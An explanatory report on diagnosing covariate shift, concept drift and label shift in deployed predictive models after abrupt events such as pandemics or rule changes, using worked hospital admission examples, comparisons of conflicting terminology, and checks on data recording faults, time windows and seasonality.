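# Telling covariate shift from concept drift in deployed predictive models after a system shock

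## The two kinds of change and why the difference matters

A predictive model uses recorded facts to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. A hospital may use one to estimate whether a patient arriving at the emergency department will need a bed, and a bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan. The recorded facts are the model's inputs, also called covariates or features, and are usually written as X. The outcome is written as Y, and the recorded outcome of a case is called its label. Developers fit the model to past cases with labels. Once an organisation deploys the model, using it on new cases, its accuracy depends on how closely those cases resemble the past ones.

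A system shock is an abrupt external event, such as a pandemic, a jump in energy prices or a new eligibility rule, that changes the conditions in which a deployed model works. The model's accuracy often changes afterwards, and someone has to decide whether to keep the model, repair it or switch it off. That decision depends on whether the shock changed the mix of cases that reach the model, the outcome that follows from the same kind of case, or both.

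Probability notation makes the distinction exact. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, meaning how common each combination of recorded facts is. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for given inputs. Multiplied together they give the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes too. A model like the hospital's estimates only P(Y|X), so concept drift changes what it is estimating, while covariate shift may not affect it at all. Showing that this month's patients are younger than last month's establishes a change in P(X), but covariate shift also requires that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, which people tend to forget.

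### A hospital with one input

A hypothetical emergency department uses a model to predict admissions from a single input, the patient's age group. Before the shock, 30% of patients are older. The hospital admits 20% of its younger patients and 60% of its older ones, so it admits 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 32% overall. The model's predictions match these rates exactly, at 0.2 for every younger patient and 0.6 for every older one.

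Then the overall admission rate falls to 23%, which either of two shocks could explain. In shock A, older patients stay away and their share of arrivals drops to 7.5%, but the hospital admits each age group at the same rate as before. In shock B, the mix of patients doesn't change, but the hospital now admits only 30% of older patients.

| | Before | Shock A | Shock B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older patients as a share of arrivals | 30% | 7.5% | 30% |
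| Admission rate, younger patients | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Admission rate, older patients | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Admission rate, all patients | 32% | 23% | 23% |
| Average prediction of the model | 32% | 23% | 32% |
| Error rate with a cut-off of 0.5 | 26% | 21.5% | 35% |

The overall admission rate is the same under both shocks, so it can't distinguish them. The rows for each age group show that shock A is covariate shift and shock B is concept drift. A manager who adds up the predictions for 1,000 arrivals will expect 230 admissions under shock A and 320 under shock B. The hospital admits 230 in both cases, so the forecast is correct under shock A and 90 admissions too high under shock B.

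The error rates in the last row use a cut-off of 0.5, so staff expect to admit every older patient and no younger one. They are wrong about the 20% of younger patients whom the hospital admits and the 40% of older patients whom it sends home, which gives an error rate of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 26%. Under shock A the error rate falls to 21.5% only because younger patients, who are easier to predict, make up a larger share of arrivals. If younger patients had stayed away instead, so that older ones made up 60% of arrivals, the error rate would have risen to 32%, even though the model was just as accurate for each group as before.

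So a rising error rate does not prove concept drift, and the rate can also fall when drift has occurred. If the hospital had started to admit 80% of older patients, the error rate would have dropped to 20%, even though a prediction of 0.6 was now much too low. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, also point out that accuracy and similar scores depend on how common each outcome is, so a change in prevalence alone can move them and set off a false alarm in drift-monitoring software.

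A model becomes obsolete when a better rule is available. Under shock A there is no better rule, at least for a model with age as its only input. Under shock B, the better guess for an older patient is now "not admitted", and staff who expected no admissions at all would be wrong 23% of the time instead of 35%.

### When covariate shift does harm

Shock A leaves the hospital's model unharmed partly because the model has a separate number for each age group and can therefore represent any pair of admission rates. Many models are less flexible. Suppose the hospital had instead fitted a straight line to age in years, while the true risk of admission follows a curve. The line would be close to the curve at the ages of most past patients. If a shock brought in patients of other ages, the line would predict their risk poorly, even though the relation between age and risk had not changed.

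Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" and worked out the theory of this case in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). If the model can express the true relation between inputs and outcome, ordinary unweighted fitting is best in large samples, even when the new inputs follow a different distribution. If it cannot, the best choice in large samples is to weight each past case by how much more common its inputs are in the new population than in the old. In samples of moderate size, the best weighting is somewhere between the two. Whether covariate shift damages a model therefore depends partly on the model, and an analyst cannot determine it from the size of the change in the inputs alone.

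### Label shift

The joint distribution also factors into P(Y) P(X|Y), where P(Y) is the overall rate of each outcome and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs for each outcome. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. This assumption fits problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) illustrates label shift with a pneumonia model. Its developers train it on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. An outbreak need not change what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, so P(X|Y) can stay the same. But a cough that meant little in August is a much stronger sign of pneumonia during an epidemic, so P(Y|X) rises.

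Bayes' rule shows why this is the normal result:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

The denominator P(X) is the average of P(X|Y) over the outcomes, weighted by their rates P(Y). If P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, both P(X) and P(Y|X) will normally change. For a binary outcome, the shift changes P(Y|X) by multiplying every case's odds by the same factor, the new overall odds divided by the old.

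In the hospital example, older patients made up 56% of those admitted and 18% of those sent home before the shock. If these two figures stay fixed while the overall admission rate falls to 23%, as in shocks A and B, the older share of arrivals drops from 30% to 26.5%. The admission rate drops from 60% to 48.8% for older patients and from 20% to 13.7% for younger ones, so both parts of the original formula have changed. The old rule appears to have improved because its error rate falls from 26% to 23.7%, but its predictions for older patients are now 11 percentage points too high, and their actual admission rate is below the cut-off.

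Label shift normally counts as concept drift under the definition above, because P(Y|X) changes. It has its own name because a single factor describes the whole change. No single factor describes the change in shock A or shock B. Label shift would have left the share of older patients among those admitted unchanged, but that share falls from 56% to 20% in shock A and to 39% in shock B.

Label shift can leave either P(Y|X) or P(X) unchanged. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, points out that a change can be both label shift and covariate shift when the inputs determine the outcome with certainty. The odds of the outcome given the inputs are then zero or infinite, so multiplying them by a positive factor doesn't change them. If the inputs carry no information about the outcome, their distribution stays the same however much P(Y) changes.

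As Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) note in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes. A fall in the overall admission rate therefore means that at least one of them has changed, but the rate alone does not show which.

### Conflicting names

Other sources use these terms differently, and "concept drift" has at least three meanings. The broadest covers any change in P(X,Y), so shock A counts as concept drift too. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) use this definition in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, although their abstract introduces concept drift as a change in the relation between inputs and target. They then divide it into "real" drift, a change in P(Y|X), and "virtual" drift, a change in P(X). Their example of real drift is a reader of property news who buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The articles are the same as before,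 but those on holiday homes have become relevant and those on ordinary houses no longer are.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students have learned, defines "concept drift" narrowly, as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Under this definition, Shock B is concept drift but the label shift in the hospital is not. This report uses a definition between the narrow and broad ones.

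The meaning of "virtual drift" also varies. Gama and colleagues found that earlier authors had used it for an effect of incomplete data, a change in the inputs that moves the decision boundary, and a change that does not affect the target concept. In their own definition, they first require P(Y|X) to stay the same, but omit this requirement a few lines later.

The best-known attempt to standardize the terms is by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They credit Shimodaira with the first definition of covariate shift, and the sentence they quote mentions only a difference between two input distributions. Most later authors in their list added that P(Y|X) stays the same, but Cieslak and Chawla said covariate shift occurs when P(Y|X) *differs* between two times. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "dataset shift" for any change,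 kept "covariate shift" for changes in the inputs with P(Y|X) fixed, and called label shift "prior probability shift". They also limited covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and prior probability shift to problems where the outcome causes the inputs.

The proposal also has flaws. Its closing summary defines prior probability shift as a change in which P(Y|X) stays the same, but in the formal definition P(X|Y) stays the same. A reader who relies on the summary would therefore mistake covariate shift for prior probability shift. One of the worked examples also shows a covariate shift that moves the best boundary between two classes. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, that boundary lies where P(Y|X) crosses one half, so it cannot move while P(Y|X) is fixed.

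A more serious gap for anyone studying shocks is the case in which P(X) and P(Y|X) both change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues did not name this case because they considered it rarer and "impossible to solve". Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, saw no reason to think it rare, since simply shifting every measurement by the same amount can produce it. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, also report that the two changes often happen together in practice.

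Webb and colleagues have the most useful answer. They drop the causal condition because in real tasks some inputs cause the outcome, others result from it, and others share a cause with it. They call any change in P(X) "covariate drift" and any change in P(Y|X) "class drift", and add the word "pure" when the other distribution stays the same. Shock A is then pure covariate drift, shock B is pure class drift, and the label shift is both kinds of drift. Comparing inputs can establish covariate drift, but showing that it is pure also requires data on outcomes.

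| What changes | Term used here | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Gama and colleagues | Webb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the joint distribution | none | dataset shift | concept drift | concept drift |
| The inputs, with outcomes for given inputs fixed | covariate shift | covariate shift | virtual drift | pure covariate drift |
| The inputs, whatever else happens | none | none | virtual drift | covariate drift |
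| Outcomes for given inputs, whatever else happens | concept drift | none | real concept drift | class drift |
| The outcome rate, with inputs typical of each outcome fixed | label shift | prior probability shift | drift in prior probabilities | none |

More recent work still uses these terms inconsistently. Bayram and colleagues apply "covariate shift" to any change in P(X) and "virtual drift" to a change in P(X) alone. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) treats those two terms as synonyms and also calls real drift "distributional shift", which elsewhere can mean any kind of change. To know which change a report of drift describes, readers need to look for the formula behind the term.

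### What each diagnosis calls for

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still good evidence, so the usual response is to keep the model, check that its training data included enough cases of the kind that is now common, and refit it with weights if its form is too simple. Under concept drift, some of the old labels are misleading, and the hospital needs outcomes from after the shock to refit or adjust the model. Label shift requires only a single correction to the odds of every prediction, once the new outcome rate has been estimated. Lipton and colleagues show how to estimate that rate from the model's own outputs when there are no new labels.

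Mistaking either kind of change for the other does harm. Suppose the hospital took shock A for concept drift, discarded its old records and refitted the model on later patients. Only 75 in every 1,000 of those patients are older, against 300 before, so it would replace a correct estimate for older patients with a less reliable one. If it took shock B for covariate shift and reweighted its records by age, every weight would equal one because the age mix has not changed, so the model would stay the same and staff would go on misjudging 35% of their patients.

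## How an abrupt event produces each kind of change

Shock A kept older patients away, and shock B changed the hospital's admission rule. A real event can do both in the same week. Early in a pandemic, some patients avoid the hospital, others arrive with a new disease, and managers raise the threshold for admission to keep beds free. Each of these changes a particular factor in P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), so an analyst who knows what happened can often guess which factor has changed before comparing any data.

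### Routes from the event to the data

In the simplest case, the event changes who appears in the data, as in shock A. This changes only P(X), as long as the patients who still come are no sicker or healthier than patients of their age were before. Closures and new customers have the same effect. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) gives a retail example in which a once-rare kind of promotion becomes common. The forecasting model's inputs include more days with promotions, but each promotion has the same effect on sales as before.

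People may also behave differently even when the recorded inputs look the same. Alam and colleagues describe a grocery chain whose forecasts for toilet paper missed demand by orders of magnitude in early 2020. Such models predict sales from the calendar, prices and recent sales. On the first day of panic buying, those inputs would have looked normal but sales would not, which is a change in P(Y|X). By the next day, the unusual sales had become an input, so P(X) had changed too.

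A model's inputs can take a long time to reflect a shock. To imitate a recession, Alam and colleagues multiplied past sales by 0.8 from a chosen day onwards, and they reported that forecast accuracy fell from 95.5% to 68.3%. Their model uses sales from 1, 7, 28 and 364 days earlier. After a month, the first three inputs would reflect the lower demand, but the fourth would still reflect the old level until almost a year after the change.

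Shopping habits can change without making sales forecasts less accurate. Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022), in *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, monitored sales forecasts on three real data sets. The inputs drifted by a statistically significant amount during the study period, but forecast accuracy stayed stable.

Institutions mostly change P(Y|X), as in Shock B or a payment holiday. A bank that predicts missed payments from income and debt will record fewer of them during the holiday, because borrowers who cannot pay no longer have to. The effect of a cap on energy prices depends on the model's inputs. If a supplier uses income and home size to predict which households will fall behind on their bills, the cap changes P(Y|X). If the monthly bill is also an input, the cap changes P(X) by removing the largest bills.

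A new rule can also change both how common an input is and how strongly it predicts the outcome. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years. One of its inputs is whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A prescription is a sign that severe dementia is close in a clinic that prescribes the drug only at an advanced stage, but a much weaker sign in one that prescribes it at the first symptoms, where more patients take it. A clinic that switched from one policy to the other would therefore change both P(X) and P(Y|X), even if its patients were as ill as before.

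In the last route, a previously rare or absent cause of the outcome, such as a new virus, becomes common. Its effect on the formula depends on what the hospital records.

A large event often acts through several of these routes at once, so both parts of the formula usually change. Barboza and colleagues give the example of an energy company facing unusual weather and a new pricing rule at the same time. The weather changes the inputs, and the pricing rule changes how customers respond to temperature. Butler and colleagues say such joint changes are "more common than not in healthcare", but they cite no count.

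### A cause that nobody recorded

Suppose a hospital admits 80% of fever patients with a certain infection and 20% of those without it. An epidemic then raises the infected share of fever patients from 5% to 40%.

| | Before | During the epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Infected share of fever patients | 5% | 40% |
| Admission rate, infected | 80% | 80% |
| Admission rate, not infected | 20% | 20% |
| Admission rate, all fever patients | 23% | 44% |

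The same event can cause concept drift or covariate shift, depending on the model's inputs. If the hospital's model has fever as an input but not infection, the change is concept drift, because the admission rate for the same input has risen from 23% to 44%. If the model also has the result of an accurate infection test, the change is covariate shift, because the admission rate for each combination of inputs is the same as before and only the mix of combinations has changed.

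The epidemic probably also changes how many patients have a fever. If 95 uninfected fever patients still come each week, the number of infected ones must rise from 5 to about 63 to make up 40% of the total. Fever patients then increase from 100 to about 158 a week, so P(X) changes along with P(Y|X) unless other arrivals grow as fast.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, put this argument in general form. Let U be an unrecorded variable that influences both the inputs and the outcome. The relation that the model sees is an average over U:

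P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,U) P(U|X)

When P(U) changes, the weights in this average normally change, even if P(Y|X,U) does not. P(X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) can all change at once, so the event fits neither covariate shift nor label shift. P(X,Y|U) stays fixed, but checking this requires a record of U.

Formally, nearly all concept drift can be described as covariate shift with an input column missing. Adding that column helps prediction only if its values varied before the shock. The hospital in shock B could add "admission rule in force" to its inputs, and the admission rate for each combination of age and rule would then be constant. But its old records contain no patients under the new rule, so the column would not help it predict anything. Recording infection does help, because 5% of fever patients were infected before the epidemic and the hospital could learn from them.

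A rough substitute for the missing variable removes only part of the drift. Suppose the substitute is a test that detects 80% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of uninfected patients, and that admission depends on the infection itself. During the epidemic, the admission rate rises from 61% to 78% for patients who test positive, because a smaller share of the positives are false, and from 21% to 27% for those who test negative. Both changes are smaller than the rise from 23% to 44% without a test. Reddy and colleagues likewise found in simulations that adding an input related to the hidden variable improved predictions in new conditions, but not as much as adding the variable itself.

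Their simulations also give a reason not to pool records from before and after a shock. The outcome rose with the input within each set of conditions, but the average of the hidden variable differed between sets, so a straight line fitted to all the data sloped downwards.

### Whether the inputs cause the outcome

Knowing whether the inputs cause the outcome helps an analyst judge, before any outcomes arrive, whether P(Y|X) is likely to have changed. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, assume that the process that turns a cause into its effect does not depend on how common each cause is. If the inputs cause the outcome, P(Y|X) describes that process, and a change in P(X) is no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). Their example is a model that uses a DNA sequence to predict how cells will splice a gene. The sequences differ between species, but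 the splicing mechanism may be much the same.

If the outcome causes the inputs, the stable process is P(X|Y), so we would naturally expect label shift, as in the pneumonia example of Lipton and colleagues. The same input can be an effect of one outcome and a cause of another. A model that diagnoses infection from fever predicts a cause from its effect, but a model that predicts admission from fever predicts an effect from its cause, because fever is a reason to admit someone.

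The admission model was not safe in the epidemic, although this reasoning implies it should have been. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no hidden variable influences both cause and effect, but here infection is a hidden variable that causes both the fever and the need for a bed.

Their other assumption can fail as well. They find it plausible for a "mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it", but a hospital's admissions depend on how many beds it has. If older patients came to make up 60% of arrivals, the old rule would require 440 beds for every 1,000 arrivals instead of 320. A hospital with only 320 would have to refuse some patients it used to admit, so the change in P(X) would itself change P(Y|X). Banks with limited funds and shops with limited stock are in the same position.

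Label shift also does not always follow when the outcome causes the inputs. Butler and colleagues imagine a health service that extends lung cancer screening to people who have never smoked and to a wider age range. It finds some tumours earlier, when patients are less ill, so the average weight loss among those diagnosed changes, and P(X|Y) therefore changes too.

Many models combine causes and effects of the outcome. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) works out a case in which some inputs cause the outcome, the outcome causes the others, and an event directly changes only how common the causes are. An example would be a model that diagnoses infection from recent contact with an infected person (a cause) and fever (an effect). For given inputs, the chance of infection is proportional to

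P(infection | contact) × P(fever | infection)

This expression does not include how common contact is. An outbreak that only makes contact more common is therefore covariate shift for this model, but it would cause concept drift in a model that uses only fever. This result requires both factors to stay fixed, and a more contagious variant would change P(infection | contact).

### A causal taxonomy of drift

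Barboza and colleagues extend this reasoning to whole systems of variables. They draw arrows from causes to effects, give each variable an equation, and classify drift by which part of the system changes.

Exogenous drift is a change in the distribution of a variable at the start of the causal chain, such as the weather. Endogenous drift is a change in how some variable depends on its causes. After a lockdown, for instance, age may have a different effect on how often people see their doctor. Target drift is the special case in which that variable is the outcome, as when a drug dose has less effect because the patient has become resistant. Confounder drift is a change in a common cause of an input and the outcome, such as infection in the fever example. In structural drift, a causal link appears or disappears, as when a new tax begins to influence demand that used to depend only on price.

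To see what each type looks like in data, they simulated streams of 20,000 cases from three invented systems and introduced a change every 2,000 cases. They compared the inputs in windows of 200 cases with the original inputs, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure the distance between the two sets. They also fitted a logistic regression to each window and used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far its predicted probabilities had moved from those of a regression fitted to the original data. Finally, they tracked the accuracy of a decision tree that kept learning as cases arrived.

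| Type of drift | Distance between inputs (MMD) | Change in fitted predictions (KL) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | rises | rises | low to moderate |
| Endogenous | rises | rises | moderate to high |
| Confounder | rises | rises | moderate |
| Target | no change | rises | moderate to high |
| Structural | varies | varies | varies |

Barboza and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that each type of drift has a characteristic signature. Target drift stands out because the inputs do not move, but exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift all raise both measures and differ only in how much accuracy tends to fall. Even target drift may not always stand out, because by their own theory the inputs may move if some of them are effects of the outcome.

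A rise in the KL measure does not establish concept drift, since the measure rose under exogenous drift, when every causal relation was intact. One likely reason is that logistic regression is too simple for the curved relations in the simulated data. Shimodaira's theory implies that such a model's fitted coefficients change when the input distribution changes, even if P(Y|X) does not. Finding new coefficients after refitting a simple model to post-shock data therefore does not by itself show that P(Y|X) changed.

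The five types also do not translate directly into covariate shift and concept drift, because the match depends on what is recorded, as the diagnosis did in the epidemic. Barboza and colleagues match exogenous drift with covariate shift and the other four types with a change in P(Y|X). However, if a model's inputs include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its effects, P(Y|X) can change only if the outcome's own equation changes. For that model, endogenous drift (other than target drift) and confounder drift are therefore covariate shift.

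Stable accuracy can also hide target drift. In one of the three systems, the inputs included an effect of the outcome, and the decision tree stayed accurate through most changes to the outcome's equation because it could use that input. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the simulation cut the link between the outcome and that input. Similarly, a hospital model with "bed requested" among its inputs would still predict admissions accurately after the admission rule changed, because staff request a bed only once they have decided to admit.

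When Barboza and colleagues combined target drift with another type, the other type's effect on the inputs was still visible and accuracy generally fell further. But they accept that observations alone may not show which mechanism has changed, particularly when a common cause is unrecorded. An experiment or outside information may be necessary.

### Selection and feedback

In Shock A, the patients who stayed away were typical of their age group. Suppose instead that, in each age group, half of the patients whom the hospital would have sent home stay away, while everyone who needs a bed still comes. Of 1,000 usual arrivals, 660 remain. The admission rate rises from 60% to 75% for older patients and from 20% to 33% for younger ones, and older patients now make up 36% of arrivals instead of 30%. The odds of admission have doubled in both age groups, so this is label shift, although doctors judge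 each patient as before.

Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, show why selection tends to change both parts of the formula. In their example, one variable influences a second, the second influences a score, and a case enters the data only if its score exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold changes the distribution of the first variable and its relation to the second. A change in a hidden cause of the second variable alone would affect only the relation. They use this difference to tell selection from hidden causes. However, their method compares many sets of conditions and assumes that few mechanisms change at a time, independently of one another, whereas a single shock provides only one comparison and may change many mechanisms together.

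In the hospital example, the drift is real for the model's users, since 75% of their older patients need a bed and the model predicts 60%. Drift is merely apparent when selection affects the records but not the cases the model must judge. A lender faces this problem because it learns about repayment only from the loans it grants. Suppose that, at a certain income, half of a bank's applicants have secure jobs and default at a rate of 5%, while the other half have insecure jobs and default at 25%. The bank approves them all and records a default rate of 15%. A recession then doubles both rates, and the bank tells its staff to reject anyone with an insecure job, without adding job security to the model's inputs. The recorded default rate falls to 10%, even though the average applicant's risk at that income has risen to 30%.

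In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) used data from a hospital in Linz, Austria. Selection affected the 2020 labels, which covered only patients who took a COVID-19 test within 48 hours of a blood test, many of them already suspected of being infected. The researchers added patients from 2019 and counted them all as negative. They scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A boosted decision tree model scored 0.963 on a random sample from both years, but 0.917 on tested patients from 2020 alone. Roland and colleagues suggest that patients with typical symptoms have similar blood values whether or not they are infected, which makes tested negatives harder to tell from positives.

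The score fell further, to 0.814, when they trained the model on data up to October 2020 and evaluated it on November and December. Positives had risen from 4% of cases to 30%, much as in the fever example, but that rise alone cannot explain the fall, because label shift leaves ROC AUC unchanged. Either the blood values typical of infected or uninfected patients had changed, or the model had learned less. It had fewer than 300 positive cases to learn from, against about 600 in the random split, so some or all of the fall may be due to the smaller number of positives rather than to drift.

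A model's own predictions can also produce apparent drift. Suppose the hospital sends a home-care team to every patient with a prediction above 0.5, and the team prevents a third of their admissions. The admission rate for older patients falls from 60% to 40%, and the model seems to overestimate their risk. If the hospital refits the model to the new rate, their predictions fall below the cut-off, the visits stop and the rate returns to 60%. A shock that diverts the team to other work can cause the same rise from 40% to 60%, and older patients will then appear to have suddenly become sicker.

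### How long the change lasts

An abrupt event does not always cause an abrupt change in the data. A payment holiday takes effect on a fixed date, but an infection spreads over time. If the infected share of fever patients climbs by 5 percentage points a week, their admission rate rises by 3 points a week and takes seven weeks to get from 23% to 44%. Barboza and colleagues call this incremental drift. They use the term gradual drift for a period when an old and a new system operate side by side. That would happen if doctors adopted a new admission rule one by one, so that whether a patient was admitted depended on which doctor was on duty.

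The change may then reverse. When the epidemic passes and infection returns to 5%, a model refitted at the peak will predict 44% for patients whose true rate is 23%. The effect of payment holidays may reverse less neatly, because postponed payments eventually fall due and defaults can rise above their old level. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes algorithms that store what they have learned about each set of conditions and reuse it when those conditions return.

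The system may instead settle into a new state. If the infection becomes endemic and accounts for 15% of fever patients, the admission rate will be 29%, which differs from the predictions of both the old model and one refitted at the peak. In the first weeks after a shock, the records look much the same whether the change will reverse or last. The end date of a payment holiday or the course of earlier epidemics is often better evidence of which will happen. Until the outcome is clear, a hospital that refits its model has good reason to keep the old one.

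## First checks on data, time windows and outcome records

Data from before and after a shock can differ even if neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) has changed. A program that fills in the inputs may have broken, the two periods may fall in different seasons, or a hospital may have started to count admissions differently. A drift test cannot distinguish these causes from real change, so an analyst has to rule them out first.

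### Recorded and true inputs

A model receives only what a chain of forms, databases and programs has recorded about a case. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses X for the true inputs and X* for the recorded ones. The population determines P(X) and P(Y|X), while the recording system determines P(X*|X). A change in any of the three can alter the data that reach the model.

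Their example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One input is recent listening, which a program computes by joining two tables, matching each subscriber to the listening events with the same identifier. If some subscribers' identifiers stop matching, the program records their activity as zero.

Suppose 10% of subscribers have stopped listening and 60% of these leave, while 10% of active listeners leave. The join then fails for a random half of all subscribers. The records show no activity for 55% of subscribers, made up of the 10% who are really inactive and half of the 90% who are not. Only 19% of this group leave, because most of them still listen. Among subscribers with no recorded activity, P(Y|X*) has fallen from 60% to 19%, although P(Y|X) has not changed. An analyst who trusted the records would wrongly diagnose concept drift.

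A real fall in listening could produce the same records. If 55% of subscribers had actually stopped listening and P(Y|X) had stayed the same, 37.5% of all subscribers would leave. If the failed join produced the records instead, the figure would stay at 15%. The service cannot tell from the recorded inputs which rate to expect.

Leest and colleagues tested how much this matters, using public data from the streaming service KKBOX. They tried to estimate a model's current F1 score without current labels. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of predicted leavers who do leave, with recall, the share of actual leavers whom the model identifies:

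F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They compared two estimators. Importance weighting computes the score on labelled past cases, giving more weight to those whose recorded inputs have become more common. Optimal transport pairs current cases with past ones so that the total distance between their inputs is as small as possible, then uses the past labels for the current cases. The researchers simulated a behaviour change by over-sampling users with low activity, and a join failure by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score over 30 draws, alongside the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

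| | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Join failure | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

In the invented subscriber example, each estimator works in only one case. Importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X*) has not changed, so it assigns a 60% risk to every recorded zero and predicts that 37.5% of subscribers will leave. This is right if they have stopped listening, but much too high if the join has failed. Optimal transport assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not, so it predicts that 15% will leave, which is right only if the join has failed. When both changes happened in the experiment, each estimator did worse than assuming no change.

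The behaviour change was also easy to handle with importance weighting, because over-sampling inactive users doesn't change their risk of leaving. People who stop listening because of a real shock may behave differently from those who stopped before it.

Analysts can check for recording faults directly. Leest and colleagues suggest logging whether each join succeeded, how old the stored data were and which software version produced each value, then comparing these logs between the two periods. If the raw data are still available, an analyst can also check whether they still produce the same inputs. Many organisations may not have such logs. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources and found that monitoring concentrates on the model's predictions, although errors in data preparation can reach a working model unnoticed.

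An analyst who knows about a fault can reproduce it in the labelled past data and base the weighting only on unaffected inputs. In a larger test on the churn data, with missing values as the fault, the average F1 error was 0.07 with this method, 0.10 with importance weighting and 0.16 with optimal transport. Leest and colleagues had introduced the faults themselves, so the method did not have to detect them.

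They also found that a large fault can be nearly harmless. In one simulated week, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed payment code did more damage.

### Missing values that look like real ones

Shocks often change record-keeping as well as behaviour. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a US healthcare provider whose records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public health data, the true figure for adults in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated at pharmacies, stadiums or other sites that did not report to the provider. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump.

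Such a jump can also change the apparent effect of vaccination. Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated but only half of those vaccinations are recorded. Two thirds of the patients without a recorded vaccination are actually vaccinated. If the hospital admits 10% of vaccinated and 30% of unvaccinated patients, it admits 17% of those without a record. Once the form captures every vaccination, this rate rises to 30%, even though the protection from vaccination hasn't changed.

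Zhou and colleagues prove that adding a flag for missing values can turn this problem into covariate shift. The model then treats "not vaccinated" and "not recorded" as different inputs, and the chance of the outcome given each input stays the same. This holds if values go missing at random, or if the chance that a value is missing depends only on inputs that are always present. It fails, for example, if staff skip the question for the sickest patients.

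When missing values aren't flagged, a change in how often they occur can make a model's predictions arbitrarily worse than guessing the average outcome. In one example, two inputs carry the same information, but the old records nearly always contain the second and rarely the first, so a linear model learns to rely on the second. When the pattern reverses, the model does no better than guessing the average. Analysts should therefore check for sudden changes in the number of zeros and default values, as well as blanks.

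### Choosing the two windows

A drift test compares a reference window from before the shock with a window from after it. The date that separates them should come from outside the data, such as the day a rule took effect. An analyst who picks the date with the largest jump will find a difference even in data that vary at random. Some events need several dates. For example, a lockdown may change who comes to hospital weeks before managers change the admission rule. The days between these changes mix old and new conditions, so they are best left out of both windows.

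The outcomes of pre-shock cases must also be observed before the shock. A loan made before a shock can go unpaid after it, and counting it as a pre-shock case would put some of the shock's effect into the reference window. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) fitted mortgage models to US loans from 2015 and 2016 to predict whether borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind, then tested the models on loans from 2020 and 2021. Tan left out loans from 2017 to 2019 because their outcome periods ran past the spring of 2020, when pandemic relief changed how lenders recorded distress.

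Seasonality is another source of false differences. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, examined systems that flag a customer as declining when spending over the next six months falls below a set fraction of spending over the previous six. In one company's data, the rate of such declines ranged from 2.4% for comparisons centred on April to 9.3% for those centred on October. Comparing each six-month period with the same months a year earlier eliminated 37% to 69% of the flagged declines in three public data sets.

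Some of those declines may have been real, because the year-earlier comparison can miss a decline that has since levelled off. But in simulated data, stronger seasonal variation alone raised the rate of false declines from below 0.01% to 27.3%. Seasons can mislead drift tests in the same way, so if the shock came at the end of March, the emergency department should compare April and May with earlier Aprils and Mays, not with the winter just before.

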